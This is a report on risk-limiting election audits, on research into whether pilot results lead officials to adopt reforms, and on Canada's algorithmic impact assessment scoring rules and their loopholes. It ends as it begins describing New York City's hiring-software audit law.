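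*Risk-Limiting Audits*, a guide from the US Election Assistance Commission (Lovato, 2018), includes a table that gives 1,067 ballots for the same case. The extra ballots allow for a few discrepancies. The full formula gives 1,067 if the machine overstated the winner's lead by one vote on two of the sampled ballots and understated it by one vote on two others. Each pair of one overstatement and one understatement adds about 55 ballots. A vote for the loser that the machine counted for the winner is much stronger evidence of a wrong outcome, and would add about 680.

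Ballot polling needs a far larger sample because it has to distinguish 50.5% support from 50%. Random variation in a poll shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving the margin quadruples the number of ballots needed. The sample is roughly 2 × ln(1/α) ÷ m², where α is the risk limit and m is the margin, or about 92,100 ballots in this example. Lovato's figures for a 1% risk limit show how quickly the difference in sample size between the two methods grows as contests get closer.

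| Margin | Ballots in a comparison audit | Ballots in a ballot-polling audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,067 | 92,203 |
| 5% | 203 | 3,703 |
| 10% | 102 | 930 |
| 20% | 51 | 234 |
| 50% | 21 | 36 |

Neither formula includes the number of ballots cast. At a 1% margin, a comparison audit starts with 1,067 ballots whether 10,000 people voted or a million did. If only 1,000 people voted, officials might as well count every ballot.

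The figures leave out the work of finding the ballots. Scanners in polling places drop ballots into a bin in no particular order to protect voters' privacy, so finding one ballot can mean searching a whole batch. Making the manifest also takes time, accounting for 95% to 99% of the modelled audit time in large states at moderate margins, according to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026). The paper proposes weighing or measuring stacks of ballots and using random hand counts to check the machine's figures for batch sizes.

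### From four elections to a state law

Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the idea of risk-limiting audits in 2007. He and other researchers ran the first pilots with county election staff, in Marin County in February 2008 and in Marin, Santa Cruz and Yolo counties that November. Several of the staff co-wrote the report on the pilots.

Hall and colleagues concluded that the existing methods were too complex for routine use on a large scale. One of the worst problems was that commercial election software couldn't easily export vote totals in a form that the audit calculations could use. The group proposed a simpler audit that would check more ballots but avoid many of the practical difficulties.

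In 2010 the Election Assistance Commission awarded $1,463,074 in grants for research on election testing and audits. California, Colorado and Ohio used their shares to study risk-limiting audits.

Colorado had already committed itself. A 2009 law required its counties to conduct risk-limiting audits from the 2014 general election and authorised pilots from 2010. The legislature therefore set a deadline before the state had run a single pilot, which turned the pilots into preparation for a known duty. Lovato's history shows what they turned up:

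- In 2010, state officials and university statisticians studied Douglas County and found that Colorado's voting systems could not produce a record that matched each paper ballot. Boulder County tried a cruder check, hand-counting random batches of 250 ballots.
- In 2011, as a five-county project began, the state had to settle whether the public could demand to see the ballots under open-records law.
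- In 2013, Arapahoe County got round the equipment problem by scanning its ballots twice, the second time on another company's machines.
- In 2015 and 2016, counties tried comparison audits on newer voting systems. The 2015 pilots were part of a state review of the equipment.

In 2013, Colorado's legislature moved the deadline for risk-limiting audits from 2014 to 2017. During the extra time, the state's programme for a uniform voting system led many counties to buy scanners that could link each vote record to its ballot. *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (Lindeman, McBurnett et al., 2018) cites an estimate that 98.2% of active voters would live in counties with such systems by June 2018.

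The software came last. Free & Fair, a company that makes open-source election software, built the state's tool, ColoradoRLA, in 2017. Lovato reports that development and testing had to fit into three months. Counties uploaded their manifests and machine records, the state entered the seed, and the tool chose the ballots and did the calculations. County clerks no longer needed the on-site statistician that the California pilots had required.

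### Colorado's first statewide audit

Fifty-six of Colorado's 64 counties audited the November 2017 election. Of the others, six had no election and two had counted by hand. The secretary of state chose one local contest in each county and set a risk limit of 9% for comparison audits and 20% for ballot polling. Fifty counties ran comparison audits, and 47 of them finished in the first round. Six counties used ballot polling, and three needed a second round. No county had to count every ballot.

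A 20% risk limit is weak protection, since a wrong result could have had up to a one-in-five chance of going uncorrected. But the audits covered only local contests, and the state was testing its people and machines as well as checking results. Counties found that their ballot-numbering printers sometimes stamped two numbers on one sheet after a misfeed, and some had trouble keeping the paper in order.

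Statewide contests were the next obstacle. ColoradoRLA treated every contest as if it were confined to one county, although a margin and a risk limit apply to a whole contest. Lindeman and colleagues designed a way to combine comparison audits in newly equipped counties with ballot polling in the rest. By 2022, Colorado was auditing selected contests at a 3% risk limit. *Colorado's Risk-Limiting Tabulation Audits* (McBurnett, 2023), a presentation by a developer who had worked on the state's audits since 2010, reports that auditors in the 2022 audit drew 6,454 ballot cards from about 3.5 million and compared 233,223 votes on them with the machine records.

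They found 186 discrepancies. In 116 cases the auditors had apparently pulled the wrong ballot, and in another 44 they had made some other mistake. In 16 cases staff had misjudged an unclear mark during the original count, and McBurnett attributed six to limitations of the voting system. The check is clearly sensitive enough to find single misread votes among hundreds of thousands, but these results don't show that a Colorado audit would catch a stolen election.

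### What moved the states

The cause with the clearest written evidence is that these audits save work. Colorado's legislature justified its 2009 law by saying that they need few resources in lopsided races and concentrate effort on close ones, according to *Colorado Audit Laws*, a page by Verified Voting, a nonprofit that promotes paper ballots and audits. Lovato estimates that auditing Colorado's 2016 presidential contest at a 9% risk limit would have required 117 ballots with a comparison audit or 2,139 with ballot polling. The state's old audit of randomly chosen machines had examined about 32,000.

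That comparison slightly overstates the new method's advantage. The old audit checked every contest on the selected machines, while the 117 ballots would have tested only the presidential result. The time required also falls less sharply than the number of ballots. For one ballot question in Delta County in 2015, Lovato estimates that the sample would have fallen from 490 ballots to 11, but the work only from 3 hours to 45 minutes.

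Colorado was also better placed than most states to save work, because it mails a ballot to every registered voter and scans the returned ballots centrally, so staff can number them and keep them in order. States where voters feed their own ballots into scanners would save less.

Paper ballots were essential, as New Jersey's law shows, but they don't explain which states adopted risk-limiting audits. Many states have paper for nearly all their votes and still don't run these audits. Colorado's new scanners better explain when it could start, because the 2010 study had found that the old ones couldn't support a comparison audit.

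Colorado passed its law in 2009 and in 2013 fixed the start date for 2017, so Russia's interference in the 2016 election can't explain its decision. Fear of hacking better explains later adopters, though the evidence is mostly timing. Rhode Island had a mandate by early 2018, and Georgia followed in 2019. Federal security officials also helped pay for the tools. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency supported Arlo, an open-source audit program from the nonprofit VotingWorks that officials have used in Georgia (Carter Center, 2022).

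Officials also learned from one another. At a hearing of the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, an official named Nuñez described visiting other jurisdictions, bringing in their staff, and "piloting, piloting, piloting". Verified Voting (2023) attributes Virginia's 2022 law to years of educating legislators and helping local officials with pilots, though the organisation has a stake in that account because it offers such help.

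California, Colorado and Ohio all used the early federal grants and ran pilots. In 2026, Colorado requires risk-limiting audits, while California and Ohio only allow them, even though California had the first pilots and the method's inventor. Pilots alone can't account for the difference. Colorado also had a statute that set a date, new scanners on order, and a secretary of state's office that wrote the rules, trained county staff and ran the software.

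### Auditing a contest and auditing an election

A typical American ballot has dozens of contests, and a risk limit applies only to the ones that officials choose to audit. McBurnett says it is a mistake to think that checking the top race audits the whole election. Even if a state audits the race for governor and finds nothing wrong, a programming error could still produce the wrong result for a county bond measure on the same ballots.

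Auditors record every vote on each ballot they pull, so the 2022 Colorado audit gathered some data on 981 contests, but risk-limiting audits covered only 68 contests or parts of contests. The evidence for contests outside those audits can be thin. In the 2023 race for mayor of Arvada, the margin was about 1%, and auditors happened to draw 46 of the race's ballots in the county with nearly all its voters. All 46 matched. The comparison formula puts the risk that a wrong result would have passed this check at e^(−46 × 0.01 ÷ 2.078), or about 80%, the same figure McBurnett reports.

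Colorado sometimes audited contests at the county level even though their outcomes weren't decided there. After the 2022 Republican primary for the US Senate, 16 counties each audited the local margin of whichever candidate had led there. Joe O'Dea won statewide, but Ron Hanks led in some of those counties. In the counties Hanks led, an error that had cost O'Dea votes would have pushed the audit to expand, even though correcting it would have increased O'Dea's statewide lead. McBurnett would rather see officials audit a close contest at a 50% risk limit than a landslide at 3%.

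In Georgia, the dispute over what an audit proves became part of the fight over the 2020 presidential election. Joe Biden led by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million. A 2019 state law required a risk-limiting audit of one contest, and the secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, chose the presidential race. A comparison audit with a 5% risk limit would have started with about 2,600 ballots, but Georgia's pilots had used ballot polling. Raffensperger's office calculated that this method might require drawing 1.5 million ballots at random, so counties counted every ballot by hand instead, and Biden remained ahead.

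According to *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity* (Stark, 2024), Raffensperger has maintained that this "100% full-count risk-limiting audit" and a later machine recount proved the results accurate and showed that "no votes were flipped". Stark accepts that there is no evidence the reported outcome was wrong, but argues that there is also no evidence it was right, because the original count, the audit and the recount all disagreed and were all unreliable. At the time, he called the exercise a "FrankenCount", according to The Nation's *Why Georgia's Unscientific Recount 'Horrified' Experts*.

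The Carter Center, which observed the 2020 audit, was more generous and described it as a risk-limiting audit with a risk limit of zero. A sound hand count of every ballot would deserve that description, and all three counts produced the same winner. But Stark is right that they can't support a claim about every single vote, and two other weaknesses affect whether Georgia's audit could serve its purpose.

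At polling places, Georgians choose candidates on a touchscreen device that prints their ballot. If the device prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, even a perfect hand count will repeat the mistake. Lindeman and colleagues warn that a risk-limiting audit assumes a complete and accurate paper trail, and that officials need to check separately that they have one.

The other is the law. Georgia's 2020 hand count did not replace the reported totals, and according to Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws*, it remains unclear whether any audit result would. In Colorado, by contrast, a full hand count that results from an audit is binding. If a Georgia audit found that the reported winner had actually lost, it would cause an uproar before certification, but the statute does not specify what would happen next.

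Georgia has continued to make large claims for its audits. After one special election runoff, the Georgia Secretary of State's *Audits Confirm 100% Accuracy in Special Election Runoff Outcome* quoted Raffensperger as saying that the audits gave voters "100% confirmation that every vote was counted accurately". The risk-limiting audit hand-counted 37 batches. A separate software check reviewed images of all 18,380 ballots, but only for one contest, and images made by a voting system are not independent of it.

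Georgia has, however, broadened its audits considerably. A 2026 law greatly expanded the list of contests to be audited, and that November the state audited 20, up from two before, including all 14 congressional races. County staff hand-counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots, and 99.98% of the votes they checked matched the machine count, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). By comparison, Colorado pulled only 6,454 ballot cards in 2022. Much of the difference arises because Georgia counts whole batches, and one batch can hold well over a thousand ballots.

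### State laws in late 2026

Sixteen states have some form of risk-limiting audit, according to *Risk Limiting Audits Required* (2026), a June survey by the Movement Advancement Project, a research group.

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Required now | Colorado, Georgia, Maryland, Nevada, Rhode Island, Texas, Virginia |
| Pilot in 2026, required from 2027 | Connecticut |
| Conducted by the state, with no statute listed | Pennsylvania |
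| Allowed | California, Ohio, Oregon, Washington |
| Pilot programme | Indiana, Michigan, New Jersey |

The remaining 34 states have no risk-limiting audits, though every state checks its elections in some way afterwards. The federal government sets no audit standard that states must follow.

Texas has the newest mandate in operation. Its legislature passed the law in 2021 and gave officials five years of pilots before the first compulsory audit, in November 2026. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) describes officials rolling 20 dice to choose ballots from a Senate race that Democrat James Talarico had won by 12 percentage points. Critics objected immediately. Joe Oltmann, a conservative podcaster, wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit" and called for a full hand count. Lara Logan, a former CBS correspondent, complained that the audit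 looks at only a fraction of the votes, and also wanted officials to check voters' citizenship and addresses.

The complaint about sample size is weak for a race like this one. With a 12-point margin and a 5% risk limit, even ballot polling needs only about 420 ballots, and if those ballots don't support the result, the law allows for a full hand count. The dice keep anyone, including the officials, from knowing in advance which ballots the auditors will check. Logan's second demand is for a different kind of check. A risk-limiting audit tests whether the count matches the paper ballots, and its result would be the same if an ineligible person had filled in one of them.

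Maryland's 2025 reform shows how much an audit's effect can depend on its timing. The state already required a manual audit of at least 2% of precincts, but officials had up to 120 days to finish it, and it could not affect the certified results. The Maryland General Assembly's *Election Law* (2025) replaced it with a risk-limiting audit of at least one statewide contest and at least one local contest in each county. Officials must finish the new audit before the results become final, and election boards must correct the result if the audit finds that the machine count gave the wrong winner.

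Connecticut moved more slowly, running pilots in five towns in 2022 and planning another in three municipalities for 2026. From 2027, its audits will cover every statewide office, at least one seat in Congress and at least 5% of the state legislature, with a risk limit of no more than 5%. If an audit is inconclusive, the secretary of the state must order a manual recount of every ballot for that office, according to the bill analysis for the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Officials will draw the congressional and legislative contests at random, so candidates in those races can't know beforehand whether theirs will be audited.

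Alabama also ran a pilot in 2022, but in 2026 it chose a much simpler audit. After a general election, each county must hand-count at least 30 ballots from one race in one precinct. The law doesn't tie the sample size to the margin, so the audit's chance of catching a wrong winner is unknown. The R Street Institute (2026), a think tank that supports the law as a first step, notes that counties can't begin until the period for contesting the election is over. If a county finds that its scanner favoured the wrong candidate, it can repair the scanner before the next election, but the loser can no longer challenge the result. Governor Kay Ivey has described the audit's purpose as evaluating equipment and procedures rather than changing results.

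## Do test results persuade officials to adopt?

California ran the first pilots of risk-limiting audits and still doesn't require them, so officials can see a method work and leave it optional. One state's example doesn't show how common this is, but economists have studied the question on a larger scale by following up sets of trials and by giving research findings to some officials but not to others.

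### City letters that worked and then stopped

Cities often drop a new letter soon after a trial shows that it works. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) traces what happened after 30 US cities ran 73 randomised trials between 2015 and 2019. The cities worked with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses behavioural science to improve public services. In one trial, a city sent some people with overdue traffic fines its usual letter and others a simpler one, then compared how many in each group paid within three months. On average across the trials, the new messages raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%.

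From March 2021, the researchers spent a year contacting every department involved. They counted a trial as adopted if the city had used one of the tested messages at any time afterwards. That had happened in 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%.

The adoption rate is low, given that the messages should have been easy to adopt. They were cheap, city staff had helped write them, and lawyers and communications teams had approved them before each trial began. The Behavioural Insights Team shared its records of failures as well as successes, so the sample avoids the bias that comes from studying only famous adoptions, though it leaves out 27 trials that cities abandoned before finishing.

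Cities adopted 30% of the messages with a positive, statistically significant result and 25% of the rest. They were also more likely to adopt messages with larger effects, but that pattern could be due to chance. A much better predictor was whether the city had already been sending some version of the message before the trial. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of the 21 cases where they had, but kept only 6 of the 52 messages that were new. When asked to predict this gap, 118 people, mostly academics and staff of similar units, expected 11 percentage points on average, compared with the actual 55.

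The published percentages imply these counts:

| Trials that led to adoption | Positive and significant result | Any other result |
|---|---|---|
| City already sent such a message | 9 of 10 | 5 of 11 |
| Message was new | 1 of 23 | 5 of 29 |
| All trials | 10 of 33 | 10 of 40 |

Evidence looks almost irrelevant in the bottom row because most of the trials tested new messages, which cities rarely kept regardless of the result. Evidence seems to matter a great deal in the top row, but that row has only 21 trials, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

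DellaVigna and colleagues explain the pattern as two separate decisions by a city, first whether to send anything and then what the message should say. For an annual tax letter, someone already prints and posts it on a scheduled date, so only the wording is open, and the trial result bears directly on that. After a trial of a new message, the city has to find someone to take over sending it. Whenever a city failed to keep a new message, it had stopped sending anything rather than changed the wording.

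The gap was nearly the same for emails and texts as for paper, so printing costs don't explain it. The general quality of a city's administration doesn't explain it either, because the gap persisted between trials within the same city, although only ten cities had trials of both kinds. Messages were not randomly assigned to be old or new, so some unmeasured difference between them could still contribute to the gap.

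City staff gave a similar account. The researchers surveyed people from cities that had dropped successful messages, along with 45 officials elsewhere, and asked what would most help a city adopt one. Both groups ranked priority from decision-makers first, and rated reminders and stronger evidence as the least helpful. One respondent described evaluation as an "extra" on top of people's regular jobs that loses priority unless a manager expects it.

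In 22% of cases, staff reported using similar wording for another purpose or running further trials of their own, and this was more common after a significant result. These are self-reports, but they suggest that some officials learned from a trial even when the city did not keep the message. The direct loss was still large. The cities gained an average of 0.89 percentage points, compared with the 2.70 they would have gained if every message with a positive effect had stayed in use.

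### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

An experiment in Brazil seems to show that officials do act on research when someone tells them about it. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with the National Confederation of Municipalities, whose conferences bring together thousands of local politicians.

The researchers first measured whether officials wanted research. At these conferences, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, each received 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. They could bid some of the tickets to learn the result of a study on early childhood programmes. A computer drew a number at random, and anyone who had bid at least that many tickets gave up that number of tickets and saw the result. Because the bid didn't set how many tickets they gave up, officials had no reason to bid more or less than the result was worth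 to them. The average bid was 45 tickets, which the researchers valued at roughly US$36 by comparing tickets with shop gift cards.

After seeing a result, officials moved their own estimates about a third of the way towards it, though 28% didn't change theirs at all. They were spending tickets rather than municipal money, and the researchers measured their beliefs only minutes after they saw the result.

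A second experiment tested whether telling mayors about research findings changed policy. Researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. About 38% attended. The presenter described trials showing that such letters increase payment, and the mayors received a short written summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders.

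Attending raised the chance that a municipality used reminders by 10.3 percentage points, compared with a rate of 32% in the control group. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points. Tax officials gave much the same answers as mayors, which makes it less likely that mayors were saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

Hjort and colleagues caution that some mayors may have responded to the idea of reminders rather than to the evidence, and that a plain recommendation from a trusted organisation might have worked as well. They chose the policy partly because it was cheap, easy to carry out and not obviously sensitive.

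### How officials weigh a result

Even an official who wants evidence can misjudge it. Suppose someone expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1 point around that guess, and a study then reports 5. Under Bayes' rule, assuming bell-shaped uncertainty, the new estimate should be

old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate), where *k* = *v*₀ ÷ (*v*₀ + *v*₁).

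Here *v*₀ is the variance of the official's belief and *v*₁ is the variance of the study result. If the study has a standard error of 1 point, *k* is 1/2 and the estimate should rise to 3.5. If the standard error is 3 points, *k* is 1/10 and the estimate should rise only to 2.3.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compared people's judgements with this rule. Their 400 participants came from World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. Only 21% were policymakers in the ordinary sense, such as government programme officers, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Each participant assigned probabilities to a programme's possible effects, saw invented results that were randomly better or worse than they had expected, and then assigned the probabilities again.

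Policymakers knew less about the programmes than researchers did, but they started with higher expectations and were more confident in them. Overall, participants changed their expectations more after good news than after bad news, and gave too little weight to the uncertainty of results. In a simulation based on these habits, someone who reads six studies expects an effect of 4.5 percentage points instead of the correct 4.1, and is too confident in that estimate.

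The evidence for good-news bias is mixed. The bias was not significant when the researchers kept only the 55% of answers that fell between ignoring the new results and accepting them completely, and Hjort and colleagues found no such bias among Brazilian officials. But both teams found that people pay too little attention to precision. In Brazil, officials saw a Colombian study with 11 times as many participants as a Jamaican one. Relative to their earlier beliefs, they should have given the Colombian study about 11 times as much weight as the Jamaican one, but they gave it 1.8 times as much.

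Evidence affected a spending decision in an experiment by Vivalt and Coville. They asked 308 participants to divide a small amount of real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choice. Participants who saw results for cash transfers that were one percentage point better gave cash transfers 7.1 percentage points more of the money. The participants already had a budget to divide and a form to fill in, so nobody had to create a new job before they could use the evidence.

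In a separate online experiment, people judged a study's precision better from its sample size than from the equivalent confidence interval. An agency reporting a pilot to non-specialists should therefore give both.

### China's pilots in favourable places

The Chinese government has used pilots on a much larger scale, for policies as substantial as carbon trading and agricultural disaster insurance. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2025) used 19,812 government documents to assemble 633 experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions had started since 1980, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the same title. About 54% of the policies later went national.

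The pilots were a poor guide to what would happen when a policy was extended to the whole country. Wang and Yang's working paper reports that more than 80% of the experiments took place in areas more economically developed than the country as a whole. Local politicians also put extra effort and resources into making the experiments succeed, and didn't repeat that effort during the national rollout. The central government did not fully account for either problem when it interpreted the results.

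A made-up example shows how the two errors add up. Suppose a policy raises farm income by 6% in rich counties and 2% in poor ones. If the country has equal numbers of each, the national effect would be 4%. If three-quarters of the pilot counties are rich, the pilot average is 5%. If local leaders' extra attention adds another percentage point, the ministry sees a 6% gain and expects 50% more than the policy will deliver nationally. Running the pilot in more counties of the same kind would reduce the margin of error, but the estimate would still be about two percentage points too high.

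Local officials could once correct some of this by adapting a national policy to their own area. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) found that greater central control after 2013 reduced such adaptation, often at an economic cost.

### When evidence changes a decision

The American and Brazilian findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies made different comparisons. The Brazilian experiment compared mayors who heard the research findings with mayors who didn't. In the American cities, every department received its own results, and the study compared departments with strong results to those with weak ones.

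The two countries' adoption rates are also closer than the headline figures. About 68% of the Brazilian control group sent no reminders. If the mayors who attended started from the same position, a rise of 10.3 percentage points means that roughly 15% of those without reminders began sending them. American cities kept 12% of their new messages. In both countries, most governments that would have had to start something new did not.

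DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session was far more persuasive in municipalities that already sent a letter and only had to change its wording. The estimate is imprecise, and another model fits the data about as well. DellaVigna and colleagues cite similar evidence from development projects funded by the US government, where innovations that used an existing distribution network were three times as likely to reach a wide population, though those innovations may also have been cheaper to expand.

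Together, the studies provide good evidence that test results can persuade officials to adopt a change when it is easy to make and affects work someone already does. Test results often fail to persuade them when the institution must create a post, a budget line or a yearly task. The evidence is strongest for changes to letters and emails and much weaker for anything larger.

Almost none of this research concerns checks on the adopter's own power. A tax reminder brings in money for the mayor who sends it. An independent check on the mayor's spending might also save money, but a successful trial would show the mayor how often the check would interfere, so better evidence could strengthen opposition. The Census Bureau did accept damaging evidence about its own tables, but its own staff ran the test, and the result showed that the agency was failing at a duty it already took seriously.

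### Designing a pilot that can inform adoption

None of these studies compared one pilot design with another, so the advice that follows is inference from what went wrong.

A pilot should take place in ordinary sites. The simplest way to choose them is to list every office that would have to use the mechanism, group the offices by size and equipment, and pick a few from each group at random. If only volunteers will take part, the report should describe how they differ from the other offices. Using ordinary sites may also make the result more convincing to officials. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred studies from places like their own, although they had no preference for experiments over observational studies. Brazilian officials valued American studies as much as those from Colombia and Jamaica, so this preference isn't universal.

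The staff who would do the job afterwards should run the pilot, within their normal hours. If the inventor has to step in, someone should record when and why. California's first election audits needed a statistician on site. That was reasonable for a first attempt, but needing one in every county would have been a serious obstacle.

Staff should record costs as carefully as results, and separate the hours and money spent on setup from those spent on each later round. A mechanism that takes little time and money to run can still fail because nobody is available to start it. The agency should also find out whether the new work could replace an existing task, as Colorado's risk-limiting audits replaced an older audit of voting machines. If it can't, the pilot budget should include a post that continues after the trial.

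Finally, the pilot should inform a decision specified in advance. Suppose a city council wants to test an outside check on emergency purchases. Before the trial, it could commit to voting on 1 March on whether to make the check permanent, and publish the standard it will apply. That standard might require the checkers to find at least 16 of 20 overcharges planted by the city auditor, using no more than 30 staff hours a month. A check that catches only half of all overcharges would find 16 or more less than 1% of the time, while one that catches nine in ten would do so about 96% of the time.

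The purchasing department shouldn't choose the sites, plant the errors or decide whether to publish, since it has the most to gain from a failed trial. The council can still vote no after a good result, but it would have to give a reason other than the test.

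## Writing the mechanism into enforceable rules: algorithmic impact assessments

A council that approves a mechanism after a good pilot still has to write the rule for using it. It has to decide who must use the mechanism, who may read the result, what happens after a bad result, and who can act when someone ignores it. If the rule omits any of these, the institution may complete the paperwork without changing what it does.

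Governments have written the same basic idea, the algorithmic impact assessment, into very different rules, which shows how much these choices matter. An assessment might cover a system that sorts visa applications or ranks job applicants.

### Origins in environmental and privacy law

The idea of an algorithmic impact assessment comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam. An agency can still build the dam even if the statement predicts serious damage. But it has to publish the statement and respond to comments, and opponents can ask a court to stop the project until the agency has done the analysis properly.

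Governments later applied the approach to personal data, with less outside scrutiny. Canada's federal government adopted a policy on privacy impact assessments in 2002, and EU law has required them for high-risk uses of personal data since 2018. Under the EU rule, an organisation carries out its own assessment and doesn't have to publish it. It must consult the regulator beforehand only if it expects a high risk to remain despite its safeguards.

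Reisman, Schultz and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, proposed a version for government software in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018). They worried that public agencies were using automated systems in areas such as criminal justice without telling the people affected. Under their proposal, an agency would publish a list of its systems and assess each one for unfairness and bias. Outside researchers would get continuing access, the public could comment before the agency bought a system, and people could challenge an assessment they thought inadequate.

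A year later Canada made part of this proposal binding on its own departments. They have to assess their systems and publish the results, and experts review the riskier systems. The rule doesn't include a formal public comment period.

### How Canada's scoring tool works

The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, sets management rules for the Canadian government. Its Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019, applies to any technology that makes, or helps officials make, decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. It covers simple rule-based programs as well as machine learning. The senior civil servant in charge of the programme is responsible for the algorithmic impact assessment.

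The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the scoring rules as they stood in May 2026:

1. At the start of the design phase, staff answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps they are taking to manage the risk.
2. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points.
3. The mitigation answers add up to at most 77 points. If a project gets at least 80% of these, the tool deducts 15% from its raw score.
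4. The remaining score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV from 76%.
5. The level determines which safeguards the department must apply.
6. Staff complete the assessment again before the system goes live, and publish this final version on the government's open data website.

Suppose a department wants software to help decide applications for a disability benefit. The scores in the last column are invented.

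| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Benefit software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 27 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 95 |

The raw score is 95 out of 169, or 56%, which is Level III. If the department has 61 mitigation points, or 79% of the maximum, it gets no deduction. With 62 points it passes 80%, and its score falls to 95 × 0.85 = 80.75, or 48% of 169, which is Level II.

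The directive as it stood in early 2024 shows what the department gains from that one extra point.

| Safeguard | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review, with published findings | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Explanation to the person affected | General, on a website | Individual, if refused | Individual, if refused | Individual, if refused |
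| Who may make the final decision | Software | Software | A human | A human |
| Who must approve the system | No special approval | No special approval | The department's top civil servant | The Treasury Board |

At Level III, a human has to make the final decision on every application and the department's top civil servant has to approve the system. Neither rule applies at Level II. The deduction sensibly gives departments a reason to add safeguards, but the points can come from safeguards that have little to do with the requirements a department avoids by dropping a level. A department might earn the last point it needs to reach Level II by improving consultation, and then let the software refuse applicants on its own.

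The same deduction can lower a system from Level IV to Level III if its raw score is between 76% and about 88%, which is half of the Level IV range. The department that wants the system then approves it, rather than a committee of ministers.

Another weakness of the official instructions is that staff who don't know the answer to a question are supposed to pick the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. If staff in the example couldn't answer risk questions worth 11 of their 95 points, the score would fall to 84, just under 50%, and the software would drop to Level II because they knew less about it.

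### Slow use and repeated revision

Departments were slow to use the tool. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a consultation paper by secretariat staff Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, reports only five published assessments since April 2019. The paper's explanations are that the directive applied only to systems that departments had developed or bought after April 2020, the pandemic had drawn staff to other work, and some departments may not have known about the rule. These are plausible, but whether five assessments is a good or a terrible result depends on how many systems needed one.

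The review also found that the directive left out federal employees. It covered only services to people outside the government, so a department could use AI to screen job applicants without an assessment. Ministers' offices, academics and journalists had criticised this gap, and the criticism grew after revelations that the government was using AI in hiring. The review found other gaps too:

- Departments had to test their data for bias, but not the model they built from it.
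- They had to get expert reviews, but not to publish the findings or finish the reviews by a set time.
- The directive was unclear about when they had to publish the assessment itself.
- No one had to explain why automation was a good idea in the first place.

By 2024 the secretariat had closed most of these gaps in the directive and the questionnaire. Departments must now publish the assessment and the expert findings before a system goes live, and the scope clause covers decisions about any "client" and is not limited to external services. The secretariat also changed its review from every six months, which it had found hard to manage, to every two years.

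The directive still excludes systems in test environments and the offices of independent watchdogs such as the Auditor General. The 2021 version also excluded national security systems (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2021).

Use of Canada's algorithmic impact assessment has spread to the departments for employment, transport and veterans' affairs, and to the national police, according to Kaye (2024) in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*. However, the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that nearly half of the published assessments covered systems at the immigration department. Hall and Deshaies, two of the officials behind the third review, told the forum that assessments improved when lawyers and subject experts worked on them. IT departments had often done the early ones alone.

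Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in Vancouver, has used the published assessments in his work for people applying to the immigration department. An applicant may not know that software sorted her file before an officer opened it. The assessment names the system and describes what it does, so a lawyer knows what to ask about when challenging a refusal. The government also used published assessments to build the first version of its public AI register, according to the OECD. But it had to add information from other sources, including access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament.

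It is harder to tell whether the assessments have changed any system. Staff complete one at the design stage and another before launch, but only the second is published. If the first assessment led a team to redesign its software, the public record might not show it. If the team abandoned the software, there would be no second assessment to publish. Publishing both would let outsiders see which answers had changed.

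When a department doesn't comply, the Treasury Board can act under the law that governs federal finances. Its responses range from training to, in severe cases, restrictions on what an institution may do or financial penalties for individual officials. Bitar and colleagues reported that the secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under the directive. Canada's directive sets clear consequences for a high score, but at the time of their review, the consequences for a department that didn't produce a score were untested.

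### New York lets employers decide whether they are covered

New York City requires independent audits instead of self-assessment. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" their judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer must have the software audited each year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it is using the software.

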